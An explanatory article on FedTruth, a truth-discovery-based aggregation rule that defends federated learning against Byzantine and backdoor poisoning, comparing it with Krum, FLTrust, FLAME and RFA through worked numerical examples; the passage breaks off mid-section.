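# FedTruth: estimating the true global model update to defend federated learning against Byzantine and backdoor attacks

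## Federated learning, its two kinds of attack, and the search for a trustworthy reference update

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Its applications include next-word prediction on phone keyboards, medical imaging and detecting intruders on networks of connected devices. Each party sends a central server only the change that its own data made to the model, and the server merges the changes. However, a dishonest party can send any change it likes. Ebron, Zhang and Yang propose a merging rule called FedTruth in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model* (2025). The server estimates what the right change would have been and gives less weight to parties whose changes are far from that estimate.

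### One round of training

The parties are the clients, and the model they share is the global model. A neural network is at bottom a long list of numbers, its parameters, so one can treat the whole model as a single vector, w. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a group of m clients and sends each of them w. Client k trains the model on its own data, arrives at a slightly different model wₖ, and returns the difference, its update:

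Δₖ = w − wₖ

The server then forms a weighted average of the updates and applies it to the global model:

Δ = a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₘΔₘ, with every aₖ ≥ 0 and a₁ + … + aₘ = 1

new w = w − ηΔ

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets the size of the server's step. The minus sign is there because an update is the old model minus the new one. If η is 1, the new global model is the weighted average of the clients' models. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving, usually with a different group of clients each time, since phones run out of battery and lose their connection.

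Each defence below either chooses the weights aₖ or replaces the weighted average with something else. The standard choice of weights is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It weights each client by its share of the training data, so if client k has nₖ examples, then aₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + … + nₘ). Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 images get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The aim is a model with a low average error over all the clients' data, and FedAvg works well for this when every client is honest.

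FedAvg weights each client's update by the amount of data the client reports, without verifying the figure. If nine clients truthfully report 100 images each and a tenth claims 900, the tenth gets half of the total weight. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out this weakness and gives every client the same weight, 1/m, as much earlier work on backdoors had done. Equal weights prevent a client from gaining influence by lying about the size of its dataset, but they don't limit the size of its update.

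Honest clients' updates also differ from one another. Data are iid (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Real clients' data are mostly non-iid, meaning that the distribution differs between clients. Ebron and colleagues simulate this in their experiments with label skew, where all clients hold the same number of images but most of each client's images share one primary label. At their default setting of 0.8, a client with 100 images of handwritten digits might hold 80 sevens and 20 images of other digits. Training mostly on sevens changes the model's parameters differently from training mostly on threes, so the updates vary even in a round with no attackers.

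### Byzantine and backdoor attacks

In a Byzantine attack, malicious clients send arbitrary updates to ruin the global model or keep it from converging. The name comes from distributed computing, where a component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way. For example, a client might ignore its images of digits and return random numbers as its update. If enough of these updates enter the average, the model never learns to recognize digits.

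A backdoor attack aims more narrowly to make the model give a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs while working normally on everything else. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a database of street signs in which the attacker relabels pictures of a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h. A model with this backdoor reads other signs correctly, so the problem is hard to detect from its overall accuracy. For this reason they regard backdoors as the harder case. A server can catch crude sabotage by testing the models that clients upload, if it has test data, but a backdoored model passes any test that leaves out the attacker's inputs.

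Attackers can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, they tamper with the training examples by changing labels or adding a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. In model poisoning, they tamper with the training process or the finished update. The simplest form is boosting, which means multiplying an update by some factor before sending it.

A small example shows why boosting works so well against an average. Suppose a model has one parameter and five equally weighted clients. Four honest clients send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, which average 1.0. The fifth client is an attacker and sends −1. The average falls to 0.6, which slows training but doesn't reverse it. If the attacker multiplies its update by 10 and sends −10, the average becomes (4.0 − 10)/5 = −1.2, moving the parameter further backwards than the honest clients alone would have moved it forwards. Because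 FedAvg doesn't limit how far one client can move the average, an attacker who can guess the honest total of 4.0 can set the average to any target T by sending 5T − 4.0.

Ebron and colleagues use a factor of 10 in their main Byzantine experiments. For boosted backdoors, the longer preprint of the same work, *Identifying the Truth of Global Model* (2023), uses a smaller factor, the number of clients in the round divided by the number of attackers. With ten clients and three attackers, this is 10/3. If all clients have equal weight and each attacker sends the same malicious update u multiplied by 10/3, their joint contribution to the average is 3 × 1/10 × 10/3 × u = u. The average therefore contains the full malicious update plus the honest clients' share.

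Boosting makes an update large and easy to spot, so attackers have reason to disguise it. The constrain-and-scale attack does this by keeping the malicious model close to an honest one before scaling it up. In the preprint's version, each malicious client trains one honest model and one poisoned model, averages them, and boosts the result.

### Where earlier defences find their reference

The server receives m update vectors but cannot see the data behind them, and in most settings it has no data of its own. It can still measure how far each vector lies from what a harmless update would look like in that round. Many defences make this comparison, but they differ in where they get the harmless reference and how they treat updates far from it.

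Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Stainer published in 2017, looks for the reference in the tightest group of updates. The server sums each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the lowest total as the global update. In the example above, Krum picks 0.9 when set to allow for one attacker. Ebron and colleagues object that this wastes the other clients' work in that round, and that Krum assumes iid data among honest clients.

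The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen, Ramchandran and Bartlett analysed in 2018, treat each parameter separately. The median rule takes the middle of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Both give 0.9 in the example, and the −10 has no more effect than a −2 would have. Ebron and colleagues class the "trimmed median" with Krum as a rule that trains the global model on only one client's dataset per round. This is an overstatement, because the middle value can come from a different client at every parameter and the trimmed mean always combines several clients' values. They also object, more fairly, that these rules discard extreme values regardless of who sent them, although a client with rare data may have good reason to send such values.

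FLTrust, by Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong (2021), gets its reference update from the server rather than from the clients' updates. The server keeps a root dataset, a small collection of clean examples, and trains on it in every round to produce its own update. Each client gets a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, with negative scores set to zero. The server then rescales the updates to a common length and averages them, weighted by trust score. The −10 in the example points directly away from any sensible reference, so it gets a weight of zero, and the rescaling removes the benefit of boosting. The method depends on having the root dataset, a requirement Ebron and colleagues consider impractical in many applications. A clean and representative sample may indeed be hard to get where privacy or law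 keeps the data with the clients.

FLAME, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, has three steps. The server first clusters the updates by direction and discards those that point away from the main group. It then clips the remaining updates, shortening any that are too long, and finally adds random noise to the merged model to remove what is left of a backdoor. Noise alone could remove the backdoor, but the amount required would spoil the model for ordinary use, so the first two steps reduce how much is needed. The clustering method chooses the number of clusters afresh each round because, if the number were fixed, an attacker could plant as many different backdoors as there are clusters, and at least one would probably be grouped with the honest updates. Ebron and colleagues again object that clipping and noise also weaken the contributions of honest clients whose data are unusual.

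### What FedTruth proposes

FedTruth is based on truth discovery, a family of methods for settling conflicts between sources of unknown reliability. For example, if several websites give different release dates for the same film and there is no independent record of their reliability, truth discovery estimates the date and each site's reliability together. It assumes that reliable sources tend to be close to the truth. In FedTruth, the clients are the sources and their updates are the conflicting reports. The server computes a weighted average of all the updates, giving less weight to those farther from the average, and repeats the calculation until the average and weights settle. It uses the result, the estimated true update, as the reference and applies it to the global model. By contrast, FLTrust needs a separate reference before it can assign weights.

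Two other groups had already applied truth discovery to federated learning in 2022. In RobustFed, by Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, the server weights each client by a reliability score estimated in the previous round. Ebron and colleagues observe that an attacker can therefore behave well in one round to earn a high score, then attack in the next. They add that the scores have no upper limit, so multiplying updates by them may enlarge the updates. TDFL, by Xu and colleagues, applies clustering and clipping filters before truth discovery. FedTruth has no filter, and it uses weights from the current round that always sum to 1.

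Ebron and colleagues set three goals for FedTruth. It should work without a root dataset or assumptions about how honest or malicious data are distributed. It should take account of what every honest client can contribute, including those with under-represented data. And it should reduce the influence of poisoned updates. Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME to meet the first goal too, but it differs on the second because it discards whole updates, whereas FedTruth discards none. The second goal is in tension with the third because, as Ebron and colleagues remark, a server without clean data can hardly tell a malicious outlier from a valuable one. Any weight the rule gives to honest outliers is therefore also available to an attacker who sends a similar update.

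FedTruth's threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, allows malicious clients to collude, poison their data, and alter their models directly. They have full knowledge of the system, including everything the server shares during training. They cannot access honest clients' devices or data, and they make up at most half of the clients in any round. The threat model also assumes that the server combines the updates honestly. However, the server must see each client's update to measure distances, and FedTruth does not hide the updates from a server that is honest but curious. Nguyen and colleagues address this concern for FLAME with a cryptographic protocol that keeps individual updates private.

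### Publication history

Ebron and Yang (2023) first presented the method in a preprint on 17 November 2023, titled *FedTruth: Byzantine-Robust and Backdoor-Resilient Federated Learning Framework*. The second version, dated 10 March 2025, had the present title with "full version" added. Zhang joined as an author for the 2025 paper.

A shorter version of the paper appears in the third volume of *Information Security and Privacy* (Susilo, 2025), the proceedings of the 30th Australasian Conference on Information Security and Privacy, held in Wollongong, Australia, on 14–16 July 2025. According to the publisher's description on the bookseller Akademika's site, the organisers chose 54 full papers and 6 short ones from 181 submissions, and the contents list places FedTruth among the full papers on AI security and privacy. The conference paper refers readers to the full version for further experiments,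 but some of the backdoor results differ between the versions, so a figure for FedTruth's performance is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) continued the research on adaptive weights in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. They include the weights in the optimisation problem and learn them along with the model.

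## How the server estimates the true update

FedTruth bases its method for estimating the true update on truth discovery. This approach comes from data management, where databases and websites often disagree about a fact.

### Truth discovery

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with the height of Mount Everest. The top results of a Google search included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. A majority vote picks 29,035, the most common figure, but the survey takes Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 as correct. Voting and averaging treat all sources as equally reliable, whereas truth discovery estimates each source's reliability along with the true value, usually without any answers known to be correct.

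The principle behind it is that reliable sources give answers near the truth, which makes the problem circular. Finding the truth with a weighted vote or average requires knowing the sources' reliabilities, but working those out from the sources' errors requires knowing the truth. Most methods therefore start with a rough guess at the truth, such as an ordinary average, and alternate between the two calculations until the answers settle.

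*Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) illustrates its method, CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data), with three databases that list the city and height of five people. The first database correctly gives Joe's city as DC, but the other two say New York, so a simple vote gets it wrong. The third database also has every height wrong by at least 10 centimetres, which lowers the weight CRH gives it. After one pass, the databases have weights of 0.273, 0.252 and 0.135, and New York still wins by 0.387 to 0.273. After the second pass, the weights are 0.555, 0.454 and 0.015, and DC wins by 0.555 to 0.469. The third pass changes none of the answers.

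In this example, errors in the heights reduce a database's influence on the cities. FedTruth pools evidence in the same way. It treats each model parameter as a question and each client's update as a set of answers to all the questions, and a single distance measures how far those answers are from the estimate. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, many such methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right on every question. They also assume that sources don't copy from each other, so false answers tend to scatter while true ones agree. An honest client with noisy data fits this second assumption reasonably well, but colluding attackers can break it by all sending the same false update.

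### The objective and the loop

Ebron and colleagues express the circular principle as a minimisation problem. The server looks for an estimated true update Δ* and a set of numbers p₁, …, pₘ that make the following sum as small as possible:

D = g(p₁)·d(Δ*, Δ₁) + … + g(pₘ)·d(Δ*, Δₘ), with p₁ + … + pₘ = 1

Here d is a distance between two updates, such as the Euclidean distance. Client k's distance share, pₖ, is its distance from the estimate divided by the sum of all clients' distances. The paper calls this share the client's "performance", which is confusing because a larger value is worse. The weighting function g turns a distance share into a weight. It must be decreasing so that more distant clients get less weight, and the paper suggests 1/p or −log p.

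The shares must sum to 1 because the server could otherwise reduce the weighted sum of distances to zero or below, whatever the estimate, by making every p enormous. Under this constraint, lowering one client's weight means raising another's, and the weighted sum is smallest when the clients with the largest distances get the lowest weights. If g is −log p, this is the same objective that Li and colleagues use in CRH, which RobustFed and TDFL also draw on.

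The server finds the estimate with a loop:

1. Take an average of the updates as the first estimate. This can be a simple average or the FedAvg result.
2. Compute the distance dₖ from the estimate to each client's update.
3. Compute each distance share, pₖ = dₖ / (d₁ + … + dₘ).
4. Turn the shares into weights that sum to 1, aₖ = g(pₖ) / (g(p₁) + … + g(pₘ)).
5. Compute a new estimate, Δ* = a₁Δ₁ + … + aₘΔₘ, and return to step 2.

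The loop stops when a pass changes the result by less than a threshold, which Ebron and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶ in their experiments. The server then applies the last estimate to the global model as that round's update.

### Two passes with five clients

Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10. The first four are honest and average 1.0, while the fifth comes from an attacker who has boosted it. The simple average of all five is 2.8. The table shows the next two passes if g is 1/p.

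| Update | Distance from 2.8 | Distance share | 1/p | Weight in pass 1 | Distance from 1.53 | Weight in pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.125 | 8.00 | 0.235 | 0.53 | 0.242 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.118 | 8.47 | 0.249 | 0.43 | 0.298 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.132 | 7.58 | 0.223 | 0.63 | 0.203 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.125 | 8.00 | 0.235 | 0.53 | 0.242 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.059 | 8.47 | 0.015 |

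In the first pass, the attacker accounts for half of the total distance, so its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.059. The new estimate, about 1.53, is much closer to the honest updates. In the second pass, the attacker's share of the total distance therefore rises to 0.80, its weight falls to 0.015, and the estimate becomes about 1.15.

The loop works here because each better estimate leads to better weights in the next step. This depends on the first average being closer to the honest clients' updates than to the attacker's. If three of the five clients had sent 10, the first average would have been about 6.4, closer to the attackers' updates, and the loop would have moved the estimate towards 10.

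In the second pass, the honest client at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.203 and the one at 1.1 gets 0.298, although they are equally far from the honest average. The weights differ because the attacker is still pulling the estimate upwards, away from the client at 0.9.

### How the loop differs from the objective

Ebron and colleagues describe the loop as coordinate descent, which minimises an objective over one group of variables while holding the rest fixed, then swaps the groups. Every step of a true coordinate descent lowers the objective or leaves it unchanged, but FedTruth's steps don't always do so.

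The first discrepancy is in the distance shares. With the estimate held fixed, the standard way to find the best p under the constraint is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which gives one equation per client:

g′(pₖ)·dₖ + λ = 0

where g′ is the slope of g and λ is the same constant for every client. If g is −log p, its slope is −1/p and the solution is pₖ = dₖ/λ. The shares are then proportional to the distances, exactly as in step 3, and Li and colleagues prove this as a theorem for CRH. If g is 1/p, however, its slope is −1/p² and the solution is pₖ = √(dₖ/λ), so the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the distances. In the first pass of the example, this would give the attacker a weight of 0.11, about twice the 0.059 that FedTruth gives it. With 1/p, step 3 is therefore harsher on outliers than the stated objective requires.

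The second discrepancy is in the averaging. With the weights held fixed, a weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances. For a single parameter, the weighted sum of unsquared distances is minimised by the weighted median, the value with about half of the total weight on each side. Li and colleagues prove the first result and state the second, omitting its proof because it is similar. They warn that the weighted average is sensitive to outliers and prefer the weighted median for noisy data. In the example, the weighted median would have reached 1.0 after one pass, while the weighted average was still at 1.53.

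Ebron and colleagues also state, too strongly, that the method is certain to converge as long as g is decreasing and differentiable. The function g(p) = 1 − p meets both conditions, but its slope is −1 everywhere, so the equation above can't hold for clients at different distances. The minimum then puts the entire share on the farthest client. Both functions they suggest are convex, meaning they curve upwards, which ensures that there is a single best answer each time p is chosen. But this doesn't establish that the alternating loop converges. Li and colleagues prove convergence only for squared distance and similar measures, for which the averaging step is also exact.

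FedTruth's loop is better justified when it uses 1/p with Euclidean distance. The sum of all distances then cancels out in step 4, leaving each client with a weight proportional to 1/dₖ. This makes the loop equivalent to Weiszfeld's algorithm, a classical way of finding the geometric median, so it minimises the clients' total distance from the estimate. That objective is well understood, but it is not the one that Ebron and colleagues write down. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) had already used a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm to combine clients' models in a method called RFA, described in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*.

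In the example, the geometric median is 1.0. The next estimates are about 1.07, 1.06 and 1.04, and the change falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 22 passes. If an estimate exactly equals a client's update, the distance is zero and 1/p is undefined. RFA avoids this by setting a minimum distance. *FedSECA* (2024) gives RFA's weights as proportional to 1/max(distance, ε), where ε is a small constant. FedTruth's formula has no such minimum. An exact match is unlikely in a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, but an implementation would still need to handle it.

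### Lower weights instead of exclusion

The loop never classifies a client as honest or malicious. The weight 1/p is positive however far an update is from the estimate, and −log p reaches zero only if every other client's update exactly equals the estimate. An attacker therefore keeps some weight in practice, and its effect on the global model is that weight multiplied by the size of its update. After two passes in the example, the attacker has only 1.5% of the weight but still adds 0.15 to an estimate that should be 1.0.

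In the full version of the paper, Ebron and colleagues write that the principle can "eliminate the impacts of malicious model updates". In the same sentence of the conference version they write "minimize", which fits the method better.

Some honest clients also lose weight. If the loop in the example keeps running, the two clients that sent exactly 1.0 get almost all the weight, because their distance from the estimate shrinks towards zero. By the twelfth pass, the honest clients at 0.9 and 1.1 have less than 1% each, which is still more than the attacker's share of less than 0.01%. A real model has many more dimensions, and its updates rarely coincide, so the weights should be more even. Still, the formula doesn't guarantee honest clients a minimum weight.

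Parsa and colleagues also replace the detection and removal of suspicious clients with continuous weights, but they add two limits. They cap each client's weight and allow only a fixed number of clients to have non-zero weights. For example, with ten clients, seven non-zero weights and a cap of 1/7, the server must drop three clients and average the other seven equally. FedTruth has neither limit, so it can't drop a useful client altogether, but it also can't fully remove an attacker or stop a few clients from dominating a round.

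To expel clients, the server would need an additional rule. Ebron and colleagues suggest excluding clients with a poor record over earlier rounds, and say they constrained the shares partly to help assess each client's contribution. They also point out that exclusion may reduce the diversity of the training data.

### Running the loop on each layer

A neural network consists of layers, each with its own parameters. In the basic version of FedTruth, the server joins all the layers into one long vector and gives each client a single weight. A variant, FedTruth-layer, runs the loop separately on each layer, so a client might get a weight of 0.12 in the first layer and 0.03 in the last. The server then puts the estimated layers back together to form the global update.

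The variant relaxes the assumption that a source is equally reliable on every question. It may help against an attack that changes only a small part of the network. Suppose that honest clients' updates are typically 10 away from the estimate in a large layer and 1 away in a small layer, while an attacker's update is 10 away in the large layer and 3 away in the small one. Over both layers, the Euclidean distances are √(10² + 1²) = 10.05 for an honest client and √(10² + 3²) = 10.44 for the attacker. With weights of 1/p, the attacker gets 96% of an honest client's weight when the layers are combined, but a third of it on the small layer when each layer is weighted separately.

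Ebron and colleagues say they designed FedTruth-layer to be more sensitive to stealthy attacks, although they find that the two variants perform similarly in most of their tests. One possible drawback is that different clients may dominate different layers. The result is then no longer a weighted average of whole updates, and it may separate parts of the network that were trained together. A more certain drawback is the extra computation, because the server has to run one loop per layer.

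### Number of passes and running time

The full version reports how many passes the loop needs in each round when three of ten clients send updates boosted by a factor of 10. The tests use a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a larger one, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Variant | Average passes per round, MNIST | Average passes per round, CIFAR-10 |
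|---|---|---|
| FedTruth | 5.17 | 4.71 |
| FedTruth-layer, all layers together | 33.73 | 148.54 |

A single loop takes about five passes on either network, so a larger model makes each pass slower but doesn't seem to require more of them. FedTruth-layer needs more passes because it runs more loops. On MNIST, it runs eight, each averaging between 3.6 and 5.1 passes. The paper refers to eight layers, but the network it describes has only four layers with parameters. The eight are probably four sets of weights and four sets of biases, which the code treats separately.

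Both versions also state that the estimate is close to its final value after 5 to 40 passes. The measured averages for plain FedTruth are at the low end of this range.

The full and conference versions give the same running-time comparison for 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, using MNIST and three attackers. Ebron and colleagues report the figures below, which are the average seconds the server needs to combine the updates in one round.

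| Method | 10 clients | 100 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.006 | 0.047 | 1.554 |
| Median | 0.041 | 0.173 | 2.849 |
| FLTrust | 0.033 | 0.313 | 3.468 |
| FedTruth | 0.107 | 0.518 | 4.903 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.027 | 0.414 | 6.547 |
| FedTruth-layer | 0.777 | 3.498 | 29.88 |
| FLAME | 0.194 | 8.813 | 824.549 |
| Krum | 4.06 | 824.803 | 83,172.343 |

FedTruth takes about five seconds to handle 1,000 clients, while FLAME takes almost 14 minutes and Krum 23 hours. FedTruth is faster mainly because it makes fewer comparisons. It computes one distance per client in each pass, so its work grows in proportion to the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of clients, which means 45 pairs for ten clients and 499,500 for 1,000.

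With 1,000 clients, FedTruth takes about as long as FLTrust, but with ten it takes three times as long. FedTruth-layer takes nearly nine times as long as FLTrust with 1,000 clients and more than 20 times as long with ten. Ebron and colleagues conclude that both methods are as efficient as FLTrust, but this is roughly true only of FedTruth with 1,000 clients.

The figures for Krum are also doubtful. Another table in the full version gives running times for what seems to be the same test, with MNIST, boosted updates, three attackers and ten clients per round. Krum takes 0.0749 seconds in that table instead of 4.06, a 54-fold difference, while FedTruth takes almost the same time in both (0.105 and 0.107 seconds). FedTruth is therefore slower than Krum in one table and 38 times faster in the other. The running time of the coordinate-wise median differs by a similar factor (0.0008 and 0.041 seconds),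 so the authors may have used different implementations of the simpler methods.

The discrepancy weakens the speed comparison, but the work still grows at different rates for the two methods. If the faster Krum figure rises in proportion to the number of pairs, Krum would take about 14 minutes for 1,000 clients. This is far less than 23 hours, but still far slower than FedTruth.

In the table with the faster Krum figure, FedTruth takes 0.15 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.40 for Krum, 1.80 for FLAME and 3.29 for FedTruth-layer. An average client trains for about 0.85 seconds in the same test. FedTruth therefore adds little to a round, but FedTruth-layer can take the server almost four times as long as a client's training. These times come from a rented cloud machine that ran the whole simulation. In a real system with phones and slow connections, a few seconds on the server would probably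 matter less.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

A client's update can reveal information about the data it was computed from. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum or average of the updates to the server. For example, suppose two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and secretly agree on the random number 50. One adds it and sends 53, while the other subtracts it and sends −45. Each message looks random, but together they add up to 8, the sum of the two updates.

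This is enough for FedAvg, which only needs a weighted sum. FedTruth needs the distance from the estimate to each client's update, which the server can't compute from the masked numbers. Most robust merging rules have the same problem. According to *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), this is because almost all existing privacy mechanisms support only linear operations, such as sums, while robust rules are often non-linear. In FedTruth, the distances and the division in step 4 are non-linear.

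Pillutla and colleagues avoid this problem in RFA by moving the distance calculation to the clients. The server sends out its current estimate. Each client measures how far its model is from that estimate, uses the distance to compute its weight, and enters the weight and model into the secure protocol. The server receives only the weighted average, which becomes the next estimate. They report that three passes are enough in practice, so RFA needs three times as much communication as ordinary averaging.

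FedTruth could run in the same way. With 1/p and Euclidean distance, it uses the same weights as RFA, apart from the floor on the distance. With −log p, the clients would also need the sum of all distances, which the server could obtain through one more secure sum per pass. At the measured average of about five passes, FedTruth would require at least five times as much communication as ordinary averaging. The server would also receive several different averages of the same updates, which might reveal more than a single average would.

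However, this arrangement trusts each client to report its own weight. In the example with five clients, the honest weights before normalisation are all between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first pass. If the attacker claims a weight of 1,000, the next estimate is 9.98. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that RFA allows malicious clients to send any model but requires them to follow the rules while the server combines the models. If they can also cheat at that stage, no method built only from secure averages can be robust. FedTruth's threat model assumes attackers who can alter their models at will and who would therefore have no reason to report their distances truthfully.

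Pillutla and colleagues suggest combining RFA with secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. In *FedServing*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2020) use enclaves for truth discovery, but on the predictions of finished models rather than on updates during training. Each participant sends its predictions to the enclave through an authenticated channel, the enclave runs the loop, and only the combined prediction comes out. If FedTruth ran inside an enclave, the server's owner would not see individual updates and clients could not falsify their weights. These protections depend on the security of the hardware, and Weng and colleagues don't analyze side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use.

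The remaining options are cryptographic. *FLAME* splits the work between two servers, neither of which can read the updates. *Lancelot* (2024) uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It also describes work by He and colleagues that combines a variant of Krum with secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking pieces held by different parties. Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing both handle additions and multiplications well, so computing squared distances is feasible. Square roots, divisions and logarithms take much more computation, and FedTruth would need some of them for every client in every pass.

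## How the weighting function decides what colluding clients keep

Ebron and colleagues offer 1/p and −log p as "simple but effective" weighting functions but don't compare them. The functions differ greatly when several malicious clients send the same update. If three of ten clients do this and the honest clients agree, 1/p pushes the colluders' combined weight towards zero. With −log p, they keep about 17% of the total weight, however far their update is from the honest ones.

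### Why 1/p leads to the geometric median

With 1/p and Euclidean distance, as the previous section noted, FedTruth's loop is Weiszfeld's algorithm, and each client's weight is proportional to 1/dₖ. The loop comes to rest when the weighted average equals the estimate that produced the weights. Rearranging that condition gives

(Δ* − Δ₁)/d₁ + … + (Δ* − Δₘ)/dₘ = 0

Each term is the difference between the estimate and one client's update, divided by its own length, so it is a vector of length 1. In effect, every client pulls the estimate towards its own update with the same force, and the estimate rests where the pulls cancel. The left-hand side is also the slope of the total distance d₁ + … + dₘ, so the estimate that makes it zero minimises that total and is the geometric median. With a single parameter, the vectors can only point up or down, and the estimate is the ordinary median.

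Boosting gains an attacker little when the weighting function is 1/p, because an update ten times as far from the estimate gets a tenth of the weight, so its pull on the estimate stays the same. With 1/p, the method also has the geometric median's known guarantees, although the conference version of the FedTruth paper does not mention the geometric median.

Pillutla and colleagues state one such guarantee for RFA. Let R be the distance from any reference point, such as the honest average, to the farthest honest update. If attackers hold a share θ of the total weight, with θ below one half, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times R of the reference point, whatever the attackers send. The factor is 3.5 when attackers hold 30% of the weight, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may be much smaller.

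RFA combines the clients' models, while FedTruth combines their updates. This doesn't affect the geometric median, because each model is the global model minus an update, so the distances between the points are the same. It matters more that RFA also multiplies each client's weight by its share of the training data, because three of ten clients could control the median by claiming to hold more than half of the data. FedTruth uses the reported amounts of data at most for its first estimate.

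The tests by Pillutla and colleagues are independent evidence about the rule the two methods share. In one attack, the corrupted clients chose models that made the ordinary average the negative of what it would otherwise have been. FedAvg diverged in nearly all of these tests, while RFA converged. When the training data was corrupted, for example with inverted images or reversed text, RFA did better than FedAvg on a linear model and about as well on the two neural networks. The geometric median therefore seems to help most against extreme updates.

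### Ten clients, some of them colluding

To compare the functions exactly in a simplified case, suppose that f of n clients collude and the honest clients all send the same update. The colluders all send another update, at a distance L from the honest one. Every weighted average then lies on the line between the two updates. If the colluders' total weight is q, the estimate is qL from the honest update and (1 − q)L from the colluders' update.

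For three colluders among ten clients, the simple average gives q = 0.3. The first pass then looks like this:

| | Each honest client | Each colluder |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the estimate | 0.3L | 0.7L |
| Distance share | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| 1/p | 14 | 6 |
| −log p | 2.64 | 1.79 |

The distances add up to 7 × 0.3L + 3 × 0.7L = 4.2L, and L cancels out of the shares. With 1/p, the seven honest clients total 98 and the three colluders 18, so the colluders' new weight is 18/116, or 15.5%. With −log p, the totals are 18.47 and 5.38, so the colluders keep 22.5%.

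The general rule for 1/p is easiest to see in terms of odds, meaning the colluders' total weight divided by the honest clients' total weight. Before a pass, the odds are q/(1 − q). The pass gives each honest client a weight proportional to 1/q and each colluder a weight proportional to 1/(1 − q), so

new odds = [f/(1 − q)] / [(n − f)/q] = f/(n − f) × old odds

Each pass multiplies the odds by f/(n − f). This factor is below 1 whenever the colluders are a minority, so their weight shrinks towards zero. The −log p function has no such simple formula, but repeating the calculation gives these total weights for the colluders.

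| Function | Colluders among ten | Simple average | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | After 5 passes | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p | 2 | 20% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 1/p | 3 | 30% | 15.5% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 1/p | 4 | 40% | 30.8% | 16.5% | 8.1% | 0 |
| −log p | 2 | 20% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| −log p | 3 | 30% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 17.5% | 17.3% |
| −log p | 4 | 40% | 35.8% | 33.3% | 32.8% | 32.7% |

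Running one more pass from q = 0.173 confirms the final weight for three colluders. The distance is 0.173L for each honest client and 0.827L for each colluder. The corresponding shares are 0.047 and 0.224, and their negative logarithms are 3.06 and 1.50. These add up to 21.4 for the honest clients and 4.5 for the colluders, so the colluders again get 17.3% of the weight.

Under −log p, the colluders keep some weight because they split the total distance among themselves. If the estimate nearly matched the honest update, the three colluders would account for nearly all of the total distance, but each one's share would be only about a third, which gives a value of about 1.10, well above zero. An honest client's value rises only slowly as the estimate approaches its update. Even if the colluders began a pass with 0.01% of the weight, an honest client's value would be only about 10.3, and the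 colluders would finish the pass with 4.4% of the weight.

A lone attacker does not split the distance with other attackers, so its share p approaches 1, and both −log p and its weight approach zero. A test with one attacker would therefore miss the weakness of −log p against colluders.

The retained weight matters because the colluders choose L. If seven honest clients send 1 and three colluders send −10, the simple average is −2.3. With −log p, the estimate settles at about −0.9, so the parameter still moves in the wrong direction. With 1/p, the estimate converges on 1. Under −log p, three colluders can reverse the honest update by sending any value below about −4.8, and four can do so with any value below about −2.1.

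With 1/p, the number of passes also matters when the colluders are close to a majority. Four colluders still have 16.5% of the weight after three passes, which Pillutla and colleagues consider enough in practice. FedTruth's stopping threshold can allow more passes, but a very loose threshold would weaken the defence.

The starting estimate matters less than the five-client example in the previous section suggests. With 1/p, the larger group ends up with nearly all the weight, even if the first estimate is closer to the smaller group. Three colluders among ten clients would go from 99% of the weight to less than 1% after 11 passes. With five colluders, each group's share stays the same, and with six, the honest clients' weight vanishes. With −log p, the change is more gradual, so six colluders end up with 67% of the weight and seven with 83%. An honest minority therefore keeps some influence,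 but this helps little if the colluders can boost their updates.

### When the honest updates differ

Honest updates differ in practice, and their spread changes the effect of 1/p. Suppose the three colluders are again at a single point, at a distance L from the average of the seven honest updates. Each honest update is at a distance r from that average, in a direction perpendicular to the direction of the colluders from it.

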